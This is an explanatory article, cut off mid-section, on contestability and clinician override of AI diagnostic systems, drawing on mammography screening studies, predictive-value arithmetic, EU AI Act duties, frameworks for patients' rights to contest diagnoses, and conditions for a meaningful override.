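# Contestability and Clinician Override in AI Diagnostic Systems Deployed at Scale

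## AI diagnosis in the clinic and the points where it can be corrected

An AI diagnostic system is software that uses a learned model to detect, predict or name a patient's disease from images, records, signals or text. Engineers train the model on many past cases for which doctors already know the answer, and it then produces an estimate for each new patient. Hospitals use these systems to sort breast X-rays, point out polyps during a colonoscopy and warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Newer systems take a written case and propose a diagnosis in prose.

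Any AI diagnostic system will be wrong about some patients, and one that serves a whole country will be wrong about many. The consequences depend on whether a clinician can overrule the result, the patient can challenge it, and someone can repair or withdraw the system. Contestability is the general term for this openness to correction. A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it effectively and have it reconsidered.

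Hospitals and doctors have taken up AI quickly, but diagnosis is a smaller part of that use and has not been counted well. The available figures combine it with other uses. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI working inside their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier, and about nine in ten of those hospitals used it to forecast how inpatients would fare. Among hospitals in a larger system, 86% had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Generative AI, which writes text, came later. The urgent-care journal JUCM reported on a survey of 2,174 US acute care hospitals, in which 31.5% had generative AI built into the health record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 80% of doctors use AI at work, double the 2023 figure, but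 most of that use is documentation and summaries.

### One mammogram, from image to recall

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. They counted cases at nearly every step, which makes the study useful for following a single result through screening.

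The model takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and estimates how suspicious the examination looks. In most systems this estimate is a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as positive. The German software, Vara MG, in effect has two thresholds, one at each end of the range. It tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" (56.7% of them in this study) and can show an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%. The examinations in between get no label.

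Two radiologists read each examination independently, and each may choose whether to use the AI viewer. A radiologist using the viewer reads the images before any alert can appear. If the radiologist calls them unsuspicious but the software has rated them highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. If either radiologist finds the examination suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference with a senior colleague. If it still looks suspicious after the conference, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, and some women then have a biopsy.

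At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 of the women. Among them the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of those alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They turned down the other 1,156, slightly more than half. There was traffic in the opposite direction too: 8,032 examinations with a "normal" tag went to the consensus conference anyway, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. So the alerts helped radiologists to 204 cancers that at least one of them had passed over, and radiologists found 20 cancers behind a reassuring tag. (The 204 is a generous count of what the software added, since the other radiologist might have caught some of them unaided.)

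### Why most alarms can be false

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know. It can be very low even when the other two measures are high.

Take 1,000,000 patients, 1% of them ill, and a system with sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

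| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Negative result | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system finds 9,000 cases, misses 1,000 and raises 99,000 false alarms. Of the 108,000 positive results, about 8% are true. In general, writing $p$ for the share of patients who are ill,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

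The system in the example classifies 90% of all patients correctly, yet 92% of the patients it flags are healthy. This happens without any malfunction because healthy patients outnumber ill ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than true ones. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, half of the same system's positive results will be true. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a predictive value measured elsewhere applies to its own patients.

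Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the hospital raises it so that sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 95%, false alarms halve to 49,500 and missed cases double to 2,000. Whether this is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless follow-up. Somebody makes that medical and moral judgement once for all patients, usually well before they arrive.

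*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* shows how many cancers an AI threshold can miss. Radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers, which are cancers that surface between screening rounds, and compared them with AI scores from 1 to 10. Only 17 had scored 10, while 10 had scored 8 or 9 and 19 had scored 7 or lower, which counts as low risk. A threshold of 10 would therefore have missed 29 of the 46. Lowering it to 8 would have flagged 10 more cancers, along with an unknown number of healthy women. Lowering it further would have helped less than the 19 remaining cases suggest, because in 12 of them the radiologists saw nothing on the earlier images even knowing the outcome.

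### What job the system does

How much a clinician sees before acting depends on where in the path the hospital has put the software.

In triage, the system determines how much human attention a case gets. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening, used AI this way. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, whereas in standard practice two radiologists read every examination. The software also supported the radiologists as they read.

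A system can also act as a separate reader, either replacing the second radiologist or joining the two as a third. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective screening study, the radiologists could not see the AI results. A score above a preset level sent the case to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

Some AI aids work alongside the doctor in real time, such as colonoscopy software that marks possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnostic performance, describes a randomised trial of this software in 685 patients. The marking raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in small growths.

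Alarms run in the background of the patient record and interrupt staff when a patient's score crosses a threshold. Sepsis warnings are a familiar example, and their results have been mixed. One sepsis model already used in hospitals had an area under the curve of 0.63 when researchers tested it independently. This means the model had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%, and a perfect model would score 100%.

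Text-based advisory systems take a description of the case and return possible diagnoses with reasons. The doctor can challenge the answer, ignore it or ask again. Results from autonomous systems take effect without a clinician first reviewing each one. One such system, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a trial of 900 people.

### Accuracy against physicians

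The best systems now beat generalist doctors by a wide margin on difficult written cases. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published results in *Science* for a system called MAI-DxO. It coordinates a simulated panel of experts, chooses what to ask the patient, orders tests based on the answers and revises its working diagnosis as it goes (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system named the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. It also reports a narrower gap on more ordinary emergency department cases, where the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

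These were simulations, so no patient's health depended on the answer. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital would refer cases this hard to specialists or a team. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Still, the numbers weaken the case for letting doctors overrule such a system. If the same proportions held on the same cases, the system would be right and the physician wrong in at least 47 cases out of 100, and the reverse could happen in at most 17. A physician who overruled it at every disagreement would do more harm than good. The case for override therefore depends on whether doctors can tell which outputs are wrong, a different skill from diagnosing well unaided.

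Doctors who consult an accurate system do not automatically become as accurate as the system. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is old by now, but a stronger model would not obviously close that gap, since GPT-4 could already give good answers and the physicians did not make use of them.

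Screening gives better evidence because the studies compare results from clinicians working with and without the software on real patients. In the Swedish MASAI study, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. In the German study, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, at a slightly lower recall rate. Of the women recalled, 17.9% had cancer with AI support and 14.9% without, so more than four in five recalls were false alarms even with AI. The German result deserves somewhat less weight than MASAI because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and the researchers had to correct for that statistically. Also, more than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma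 in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never have caused illness. Neither study shows whether AI support reduces deaths.

### Three points of correction

A result like this involves several parties. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds the system and places it on the market. For the German mammograms, this was the company Vara. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or health service that uses the system. Clinicians act on the output, and patients are affected by the consequences. Regulators set the conditions for sale and use and can penalise those who break them.

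The EU's AI Act divides duties between the developer and the deployer of an AI system. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical AI to fall into the Act's high-risk class. The developer of a high-risk system is mainly responsible for showing that it meets the requirements before sale. The deployer must monitor the system in use and assign human oversight, meaning arrangements that give people the information, authority and means to monitor, correct or stop it.

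The earliest chance to correct an error comes before anyone acts on it. An override is a clinician's decision to set aside or reverse an AI output for a particular patient, as German radiologists did with the 1,156 alerts they rejected. It is the fastest and cheapest remedy, but it fails if the clinician accepts a wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. It also fails if no clinician reviews the output. In the worked example, a doctor who checks all 108,000 positive results can dismiss thousands of false alarms. But the 1,000 missed patients are among the 892,000 negative results, and a hospital that bought the system so its doctors wouldn't have to read those results has no one in a position to find them.

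Once the decision has taken effect, correction depends on patient recourse, meaning whatever a patient can do to obtain a review, a correction or compensation for an AI-assisted result. Recourse is harder when an error takes a long time to discover. A woman with a false alarm learns of the error within weeks, when the follow-up tests find nothing, but a woman whose cancer was missed may not learn of it until she feels a lump. It is also hard for patients to question the software's part in a result if they do not know it was used, and nearly half of US adults do not know whether AI has been used in their care, as Mukherjee reported in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (2026).

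Both of these remedies correct one case but leave the system unchanged, so it can repeat the error with other patients. Correcting the error for all patients means changing the system or stopping its use. A deployer may be able to move the threshold, narrow the group of patients on whom staff use the software, or switch it off. A developer can issue a new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared a mammography model, which scores examinations from 1 to 10, before and after one such update. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had failed to find, the share with the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

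An update to the system affects every later patient, including those who would never have complained. But somebody first has to notice that the system needs one, which is hard to do from individual cases. A doctor on a ward sees the sepsis alarm one patient at a time and can dismiss each odd warning as a fluke. Researchers discovered the model's weak score of 0.63 only when they tested its predictions across a group of patients.

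## What it means to contest an AI diagnosis

EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that such a right is empty if patients can only say "I disagree", because that gives the hospital no reason to look again. They propose a right to effective contestation, which would let patients contest an AI-assisted diagnosis by demanding an adequate explanation of it.

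For Ploug and Holm, an explanation is adequate if it gives the patient the information she needs to challenge the parts of the diagnosis that affect her interests. If a hospital said only that a machine reached the diagnosis from health data, she would learn nothing she could use. Requiring the hospital to prove that the diagnosis is the best possible account of every sign and symptom would set a standard that few doctors could meet for their own diagnoses.

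### Thirteen things a patient may need to know

"The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics" argues that a patient should be able to contest four dimensions of an AI diagnosis: the data the system used about her, the system's possible biases, its performance, and the division of labour between software and staff. To contest all four, she needs thirteen items of information.

The table applies the list to an invented case. A 52-year-old woman has a chest scan after a car accident. Software marks a lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer, and rates it suspicious. A radiologist agrees and recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue through a needle, at some risk of puncturing the lung.

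| Dimension | Information required | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Types of personal data | Chest scan, age, sex, smoking history |
| | 2. Sources of the data | This week's scan; her family doctor's record |
| Bias | 3. Training data | Scans from screening programmes for heavy smokers |
| | 4. Who labelled the training data | Four radiologists, using biopsy results where they had them |
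| | 5. Tests for bias | By age and sex, but not by ethnicity |
| Performance | 6. Performance | 90% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
| | 7. How the developer measured it | On 3,000 stored scans from the same programmes |
| | 8. Key indicators behind the result | Size, irregular edge, smoking history |
| | 9. Alternatives, with probabilities | Cancer 60%, old infection scar 30%, benign growth 10% |
| | 10. What would reopen the decision | An older scan showing the same nodule, or no growth in three months |
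| Division of labour | 11. The software's part | Found the nodule and estimated the risk |
| | 12. The professionals' part | A radiologist confirmed the finding and recommended biopsy |
| | 13. Who holds legal responsibility | The hospital |

Suppose the woman has never smoked. She can see from the key indicators that smoking history raised her score, and from the sources where the false entry came from. She now has a specific objection that someone can check in minutes. She can also object on the basis of the training data. Lung cancer is much more common among heavy smokers, so the software's probabilities may be too high for her even after staff correct the record. If another hospital scanned her chest five years ago, she knows the old images are worth fetching, because a solid nodule that has not grown in five years is very unlikely to be cancer.

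The performance figures alone would not have helped her much. Ploug and Holm point out that a patient who knows only that a system sometimes errs can't say what it should have considered in her case, so they add the indicators, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsideration. They also let the patient ask for an investigation of her own result if the general answers suggest a relevant bias. This could involve, for example, running the software again with suitably altered inputs.

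Many rows of this table would be blank for real products, at least on public evidence. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, searched public documents for 14 radiology products certified in the EU, three of them for lung nodules. Ten products had at least some published performance results, five had some information on performance across demographic groups, and only three had a description of how people had labelled the training data. The median transparency score across 55 questions was 29.1%. One of the lung nodule tools scored lowest, at 6.4%, and Vara, the mammography software from the German screening study, scored highest, at 60.9%. A hospital can probably get more information from a vendor than the vendor publishes, and Ploug and Holm ask only that someone can produce the information when a patient wants it. Public information is limited in the US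 too. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, cite a review of 1,012 device summaries from the US Food and Drug Administration with a mean transparency score of 3.3 out of 17.

The list's thirteen items also don't cover why the threshold sits where it does. The woman can learn how many false alarms the software raises, but not who decided that this number of needless biopsies was acceptable. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) includes this in contestability, since people should be able to question the objective a system serves as well as its result. Liu and Liu call choices of purpose, threshold or population "unclaimed decisions" when nobody takes responsibility for justifying them in public.

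### The argument for a right to contest

The moral case for the thirteen items runs roughly as follows.

1. Patients have a right to privacy and a right to protect themselves against discrimination and harm.
2. AI diagnosis can threaten all of these. It may use sensitive or outdated records, treat groups differently without a medical reason, or get the diagnosis wrong. A bad division of labour can also do harm, for instance through automation bias.
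3. Someone with a right to protect herself against a threat must be able to challenge its source. Patients therefore have a right to contest the data, the bias, the performance and the division of labour.
4. Nobody can effectively challenge what she knows nothing about. The right to contest therefore brings a right to the relevant information, and developers and hospitals must be able to supply it.

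The step from protection to contestation is the most open to challenge, because a critic could agree that patients deserve protection but deny that they must provide it themselves. Regulators and hospital auditors can test a system on thousands of cases, and only such tests exposed the weak sepsis model. But an audit of average accuracy will not reveal that one woman's record wrongly lists her as a smoker, and she may be the only person who knows. The argument for contestation is therefore strong for errors in a patient's data but much weaker for bias, since a patient who sees a single result cannot notice a pattern across patients and depends entirely on what others have tested.

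Ploug and Holm later put four formal conditions on the right. It must rest on moral values, be effective in protecting patients' rights, be proportional to the burdens it may impose on others, and be an application of a more general right to contest medical decisions. Proportionality matters because a radiologist who spends an afternoon on one woman's challenge is not reading other people's scans. The last condition means that the right does not single out AI. If the woman may contest the software's reading of her nodule, she may also contest a radiologist's reading.

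### Explanation, consent and recourse

Explainability concerns whether someone can understand why a system produced an output, while contestability concerns what they can do about it. A patient might receive a perfect explanation of a wrong result and have nobody to appeal to, or she might use an old scan to get the result corrected without understanding the model at all. *From chat to act*, an article on AI agents in rheumatology, makes the same distinction for doctors. An explanation lets a clinician see why an alert for inflamed blood vessels went off, while contestability lets the clinician block a suggested antibiotic that conflicts with the patient's allergies.

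The computer scientist Andreas Holzinger and his colleagues use the term "causability" for the extent to which an explanation gives its user causal understanding in a particular context. The term describes a relation between an expert and a system. Ploug and Holm start from the patient instead, and they don't decide in advance what form an explanation must take.

Informed consent is given before a procedure and determines whether it may go ahead. A patient who agreed to have software read her scan can still contest the result. Consent also covers less than it seems to. Liu and Liu observe that a patient may decline an AI tool in the consulting room but remain in a referral queue that an AI system manages. They distinguish contestability from "voice", influence over how an institution uses AI, and from "exit", a practical way of avoiding AI.

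Scholars disagree about whether patients must be told that AI was used. Ploug and Holm hold that the patient must be told whenever a professional uses AI advice. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025), in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, think that in many circumstances patients do not need to know. They require specific consent if the AI makes decisions instead of supporting a clinician's, or if patient data go to a third party. By that standard, the woman with the nodule might never learn of the software, since a radiologist made the recommendation. That may be acceptable as a rule about consent, but it would keep her from contesting the recommendation, because she would not think to ask where the smoking entry came from.

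The notion that people most easily confuse with contestability is algorithmic recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define the two as counterparts. In recourse the person accepts the decision as correct and asks how to change it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might pay off other debts and apply again. In contestation the person believes the decision is wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. A smoker with a high heart-risk score can quit, which lowers both the score and the risk. Someone whom the record wrongly lists as a smoker has nothing to quit and needs the record corrected. (Patient recourse belongs with contestation despite the name.)

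### Design for experts and rights for patients

Much of the research that Ploug and Holm found in 2020 dealt with "contestability by design", which means building systems so that professionals can challenge them. They describe three of its principles. Developers should release a system in phases and reward expert users for feedback that improves it, let those users trace a summary score back to what it is based on, and give users a way to record disagreement with the system. These principles concern development, before any particular patient receives a result, whereas Ploug and Holm start with a patient who has a result and wants to know what she can challenge.

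In practice, the patient's rights depend on how the system was designed. A hospital can't tell her which indicators drove her score if the developer never built a way to extract them. Designers have also begun to account for the people a decision affects. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* summarises a framework by Alfrink and colleagues that lists safeguards and interactive controls, along with requests for human review and tools that let the subjects of a decision scrutinise it.

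### Objections

Some argue that it is unfair to ask more of software than of doctors, who can't fully explain their own reasoning. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, quotes several versions of this objection, including that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Ploug and Holm accept that human diagnosis is opaque and conclude that doctors should be contestable too. They say this would take different questions, since asking for a doctor's "training data" makes no sense, but they don't work out what those questions are. Until someone does, a patient could receive thirteen answers about the software without getting comparable information about the radiologist who agreed with it.

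Another worry is that the requirement could make diagnoses less accurate. Some of the best systems are deep neural networks whose calculations no human could follow step by step, and a rule that someone must be able to follow them would exclude these systems. Ploug and Holm reply that they ask only for facts about how the developer built and tested the system, and for the key indicators behind a result. This reply succeeds for 12 of the 13 items. The remaining item, the key indicators, is harder to provide because software often supplies only an approximation, such as a heatmap laid over the image. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, notes that language models give fluent reasons that do not faithfully describe the underlying computation. Only one of the 14 products that Fehr and colleagues examined had public information about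 whether anyone had validated its explanations. So the requirement need not make the diagnosis less accurate, but the patient may get a plausible and misleading account of it.

Evidence on whether patients would give up accuracy for explanation is mixed. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) had 1,027 Danish adults choose repeatedly between hypothetical systems and calculated how much each feature influenced their choices. A physician's final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the influence, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for only 6.6%. But every system was at least as good as a doctor, and the survey described the differences in words such as "somewhat better". Respondents might have given performance more weight if a system's lead over doctors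 had been as wide as that of Microsoft's MAI-DxO. Two British citizens' juries that Liu and Liu describe, each with 18 members and five days to deliberate, preferred accuracy to explainability in the healthcare cases they considered.

Few patients may ever use the right to contest. Ploug and Holm expect most people to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, and the hospital need only provide the rest on request. But it must still hold the information and train staff to explain it, even if nobody asks. Evidence of demand is thin. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to dispute or correct AI recommendations. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a later review, reports the same wish but illustrates it with a remark from the same focus groups, so it adds less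 evidence than it appears to. Patients who want the right may also never use it. A better argument for the right is that even one challenge can help patients who never complain. If the woman's false smoking entry came from a faulty data transfer, the same fault may have raised the scores of many other patients.

### Evidence that should overturn a result

Suppose the woman contests the result and the hospital answers every question honestly. She still needs grounds for changing it, and asking the software to recheck its answer isn't enough. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models on written cases. Asking "Are you sure?" without adding clinical information lowered overall accuracy, because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

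Explanations are also often too weak to justify reversing a result. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three common methods. Counterfactual explanations give a small change that would have flipped the result. LIME approximates a complex model around one case with a simple weighted sum. Anchors identify a few features that are enough to keep the result the same. Suppose LIME indicates that a larger nodule would have lowered the woman's score, which her radiologist knows is backwards. If the approximation is close enough, the model is wrong about some scans similar to hers. But it may still be right about hers, and since most models are wrong about some cases, the hospital doesn't have sufficient reason to reverse her result. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that all three methods have this limit, even if the human intuition is correct.

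To say what would be sufficient, they separate the result that the evidence warrants from the one the system gave. Let $x$ be the patient's true features, $p(x)$ the true probability of cancer for patients with those features, and $\tau$ the threshold. The system has only the recorded features $\tilde{x}$ and an estimated probability $\hat{p}$, so

$$\text{a flag is warranted if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \text{the system flags if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau.$$

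If an AI system misjudges a patient's features, she can contest the result on that ground. Even when the system judges them correctly and the flag is warranted, the flag can be false, because some patients above the threshold are healthy. She can then contest the result on the ground that she does not have the condition, which is stronger but usually harder to prove.

The false smoking entry is an incorrect feature value, the simplest kind of evidence. If correcting it brings her score below the threshold, and the hospital trusts its model, it should withdraw the flag. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people query a model with corrected inputs to see whether the result changes. This works better for systems that use records than for those that use images, because a patient can correct her age but not the pixels of her scan.

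The five-year-old scan is overruling evidence, meaning relevant information that the system never considered. The idea rests on the principle that adding information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if predictions make the best use of what is available. Medicine has an advantage over lending, the paper's main example, because a patient can often have another test, while a rejected applicant can't show that she would have repaid a loan she never got.

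Their remaining kind of evidence, predictive multiplicity, is less familiar. Developers can train many equally accurate models from the same data by varying arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. These models agree about most patients but disagree about some. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models flag the woman's nodule and 30 do not. If a flag is warranted, 30 models are wrong, and if it isn't, 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her features. In general, if a share $q$ of the models flags a patient, that chance is at least $\min(q, 1-q)$. This assumes that her recorded features are correct and that the hospital has no good reason to prefer the model it uses.

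A patient could not learn from the information on Ploug and Holm's list whether equally good models disagree about her diagnosis. Sensitivity and specificity describe performance across many patients, and she could be one of the few on whom the models disagree. Adding this information would be valuable but burdensome. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to train the extra models, that access to a model may expose trade secrets, and that replying to everyone's new evidence takes time.

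### Information without power

A patient can have all this evidence and still be unable to contest a diagnosis. As Yu (2026) writes in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, "information is not agency, and consent is not contestability". Yu notes that formal rights may fail some patients, including children and people who are unconscious, delirious or in an emergency. Unequal digital literacy and access also make these rights harder for some patients to use. A right that depends on asking thirteen good questions will favour patients who are well, educated and persistent.

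Liu describes a patient who goes into septic shock after the hospital's software fails to raise an alert. The patient later complains of a delayed diagnosis, and the hospital records the complaint. But no arrangement specifies whether the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer must reply, by when, or who could revisit the alert threshold. Liu calls this missing arrangement "answerability" and gives it five elements: who may raise a challenge, who must respond, what reasons they owe, what triggers a review, and what the review can change. A drop in the system's performance could also trigger a review, even if no patient had noticed a problem.

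Liu treats contestability as only the entry point to this process. But contesting a decision effectively should include having it reconsidered, so contestability includes a duty to respond, which information alone does not satisfy. Naming the legally responsible party comes closest to satisfying it, but a patient can know whom to sue even if nobody is required to look at her scan again this week. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, defend a right that would at least let her demand another assessment.

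### Scoring contestability

In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) try to measure contestability with a Contestability Assessment Scale. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about eight properties of its own system. It divides each property's score by the maximum, multiplies by a weight and adds the results to get a total between 0 and 1. Their medical example is a hospital system that marks chest X-rays as diseased or not and shows a heatmap.

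| Property | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness (who may contest) | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Safeguards for those who contest | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity (whether challenges lead to changes) | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
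| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

In this example, only clinicians can start a challenge. The hospital does not tell patients that they may contest a result, and it has no formal appeal process. The system still scores above one half because the scale adds its parts together, which lets good marks elsewhere make up for a missing route of appeal. A system that nobody could contest, with zeros for both openness and ease, could in principle reach 0.81.

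The weights make this problem worse. Moreira and colleagues recommend informing patients of their rights and setting up formal appeals, and in their revised scoring these changes raise the ease of contestation from 2 to 5 out of 10, which adds 0.021 to the total. Replacing the model with an intrinsically explainable one adds 0.150, about seven times as much, but would give patients no more power to challenge a result. Moreira and colleagues concede that the scoring is subjective, and they allow other users to choose different weights within the same order of priority. The mathematical definition of contestability earlier in their paper handles this better because it includes the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often. For the patients in the X-ray example, that rate would be zero.

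## What counts as a clinician override

An override may be the quickest way to correct a wrong AI result, but a "reject" button alone doesn't give a clinician the power to override.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and wants to reduce the risk. Diagnosis calls for something more specific. A clinician has a real power to override an AI output if:

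1. She has the authority to reject it on her own judgement.
2. She has relevant information that does not come from the AI alone, such as the scan itself, a physical examination or what the patient told her.
3. She has time to use that information before the output takes effect.
4. She has the skill to tell at least some wrong outputs from right ones.
5. Her decision changes what happens to the patient.

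A doctor who sees only a risk score and a heatmap has no independent information, because the software produced both. The German mammography viewer avoids this problem by holding back its alerts until the radiologist has read the images. A control may also have no effect on the patient. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A hospital example would be a "disagree" box that a doctor ticks after the software has already sent the referral.

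The list doesn't include wanting to reduce risk because that motive helps separate good overrides from bad ones. A doctor who overrules a correct result out of pride has still overruled it. A doctor can also exercise the power to override by agreeing with the AI, provided she has looked at the case herself. We therefore can't learn much from the number of overrides alone. A hospital with none in a year might have excellent software, or doctors who accept every result without checking it.

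### Ignored alerts, defaults and signatures

A nurse might close a sepsis warning unread because the last thirty were false. The patient gets no treatment, just as if the nurse had judged the warning to be wrong, but she has made no judgement about this patient. A useful test is whether she would still have closed the warning if the patient had looked ill. If so, she ignored it. A log that records only "dismissed" doesn't show whether she ignored the warning or judged it to be wrong.

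Ratification by default happens when an output takes effect because nobody objects. Suppose software clears a chest X-ray and the hospital files it as normal after 24 hours unless a radiologist opens it. The radiologist has the authority to intervene, but her silence might mean she agreed or never looked.

A formal sign-off is easy to mistake for oversight because it leaves a name on the record. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI in nursing, points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't show that the reviewer had meaningful authority. *Beyond Automation* warns that the process may remain machine-led in substance if the person signing lacks the time, training or information to challenge the output. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where someone's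 duty to verify is out of proportion to their knowledge, time or institutional power. A doctor who must sign 80 AI-drafted reports by noon, for example, has too little time to verify them.

### Hard cases

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. She has examined the patient herself and may reject the flag, so she meets all five conditions. But rejecting it means documenting her decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, and if the software is right, the patient may be harmed. Her power to override is real, but using it burdens her more than agreeing would. If the burden became heavy enough, for instance because her hospital disciplined doctors for every mistaken rejection, she would have the authority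 formally but not in practice.

The person who has the information can also lack the authority to act on it. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* sets out the rules at one branch of a traditional Chinese medicine hospital in Shenzhen. Physicians may accept, modify or reject any AI recommendation, but must give a reason if they modify the system's reading of a patient's pattern of symptoms. Nurses may reject task reminders, but must consult a physician before overriding a diagnosis. A nurse who notices at the bedside that a diagnosis doesn't fit can therefore only start an override, and whether the hospital can correct the error in time depends on how quickly a physician responds.

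The reader with seconds per scan is harder to classify, because she can have a real override for some errors and not others. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist two hours for 600 chest X-rays, with the AI's result beside each image. That is 12 seconds per scan, including the time to open it and sign. She has the authority, the skill and the image. If she is experienced, she can spot some errors at a glance, such as a large mass that the software has cleared, and she has a real power to override those. But her override is nominal for a faint nodule that she could judge only by finding an older scan, because she has no time to look for one.

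She could also divide her time unevenly. If she spends 6 seconds on each of 570 scans, she has just over two minutes for each of the other 30. This works well if she picks the 30 herself. If the software picks them, she has time to correct its false alarms but very little to find the cancers it missed, which are among the 570 she reads quickly.

### When overrides lower accuracy

Even a clinician who meets every condition can make results worse. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $w$ the share of its wrong outputs that clinicians correct, and $r$ the share of its right outputs that they wrongly reverse. Then

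$$\text{accuracy after override} = a + (1-a)w - ar$$

and override helps only if $(1-a)w > ar$.

Suppose an AI is right about 95% of 10,000 patients. Clinicians correct half of its errors ($w = 0.5$) and wrongly reverse one in twenty of its right outputs ($r = 0.05$). They fix 250 of the 500 errors but reverse 475 of the 9,500 right outputs, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.75%. This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, and a similar imbalance causes false alarms in screening. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, and here only 34% are.

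With $w$ fixed at 0.5, the room for mistaken reversals shrinks quickly as the AI improves:

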